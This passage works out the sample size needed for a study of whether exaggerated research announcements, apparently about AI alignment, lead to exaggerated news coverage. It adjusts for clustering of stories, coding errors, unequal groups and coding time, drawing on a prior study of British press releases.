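The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.30 and p₂ = 0.15, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3375 / 0.0225, or about 118.

Stories about the same announcement are not independent, since journalists read the same text and each other. With m stories per announcement and a correlation of ρ between them, the number has to be multiplied by:

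1 + (m − 1)ρ

Three stories per announcement is realistic by medical standards, since the British press releases that made the news averaged between 2.3 and 3.4 stories each, depending on the type of claim. If the correlation between stories about the same announcement is 0.5, the required sample size is multiplied by 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, so each group needs about 236 stories from 79 announcements.

Collecting more stories about famous results would not help much. If stories about the same announcement have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of them provides no more information than two independent stories. The study would therefore need at least 59 announcements per group, no matter how many stories covered each one.

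Coding errors further increase the number of stories needed. If coders mislabel one story in ten in each direction, true rates of 30% and 15% will appear as 34% and 22%. The study would then need about 216 independent stories per group instead of 118, before any allowance for clustering. Unequal groups also require a larger sample. If only a quarter of announcements exaggerate, the total rises from 472 stories to about 700.

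But the difference may be much larger than 15 points. For British causal claims it was 81% against 18%. The formula gives only six independent stories per group for a gap that wide, though it is unreliable for such small samples. Planning for a gap that wide would be risky, because nobody knows whether alignment news follows announcements as closely.

The basic design needs 158 announcements that made the news. About half of the British releases on correlational studies made the news, and at that rate the researchers would have to collect around 300 announcements. Sumner and colleagues spent three to four hours coding each paper with its release and stories. At that pace, one coder would need roughly 500 to 600 hours for the 158 sets, and double coding would take twice as long.

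A smaller study could examine only the announcements and leave news coverage for later. If 30 of 100 announcements overstated their results, the 95% margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way.
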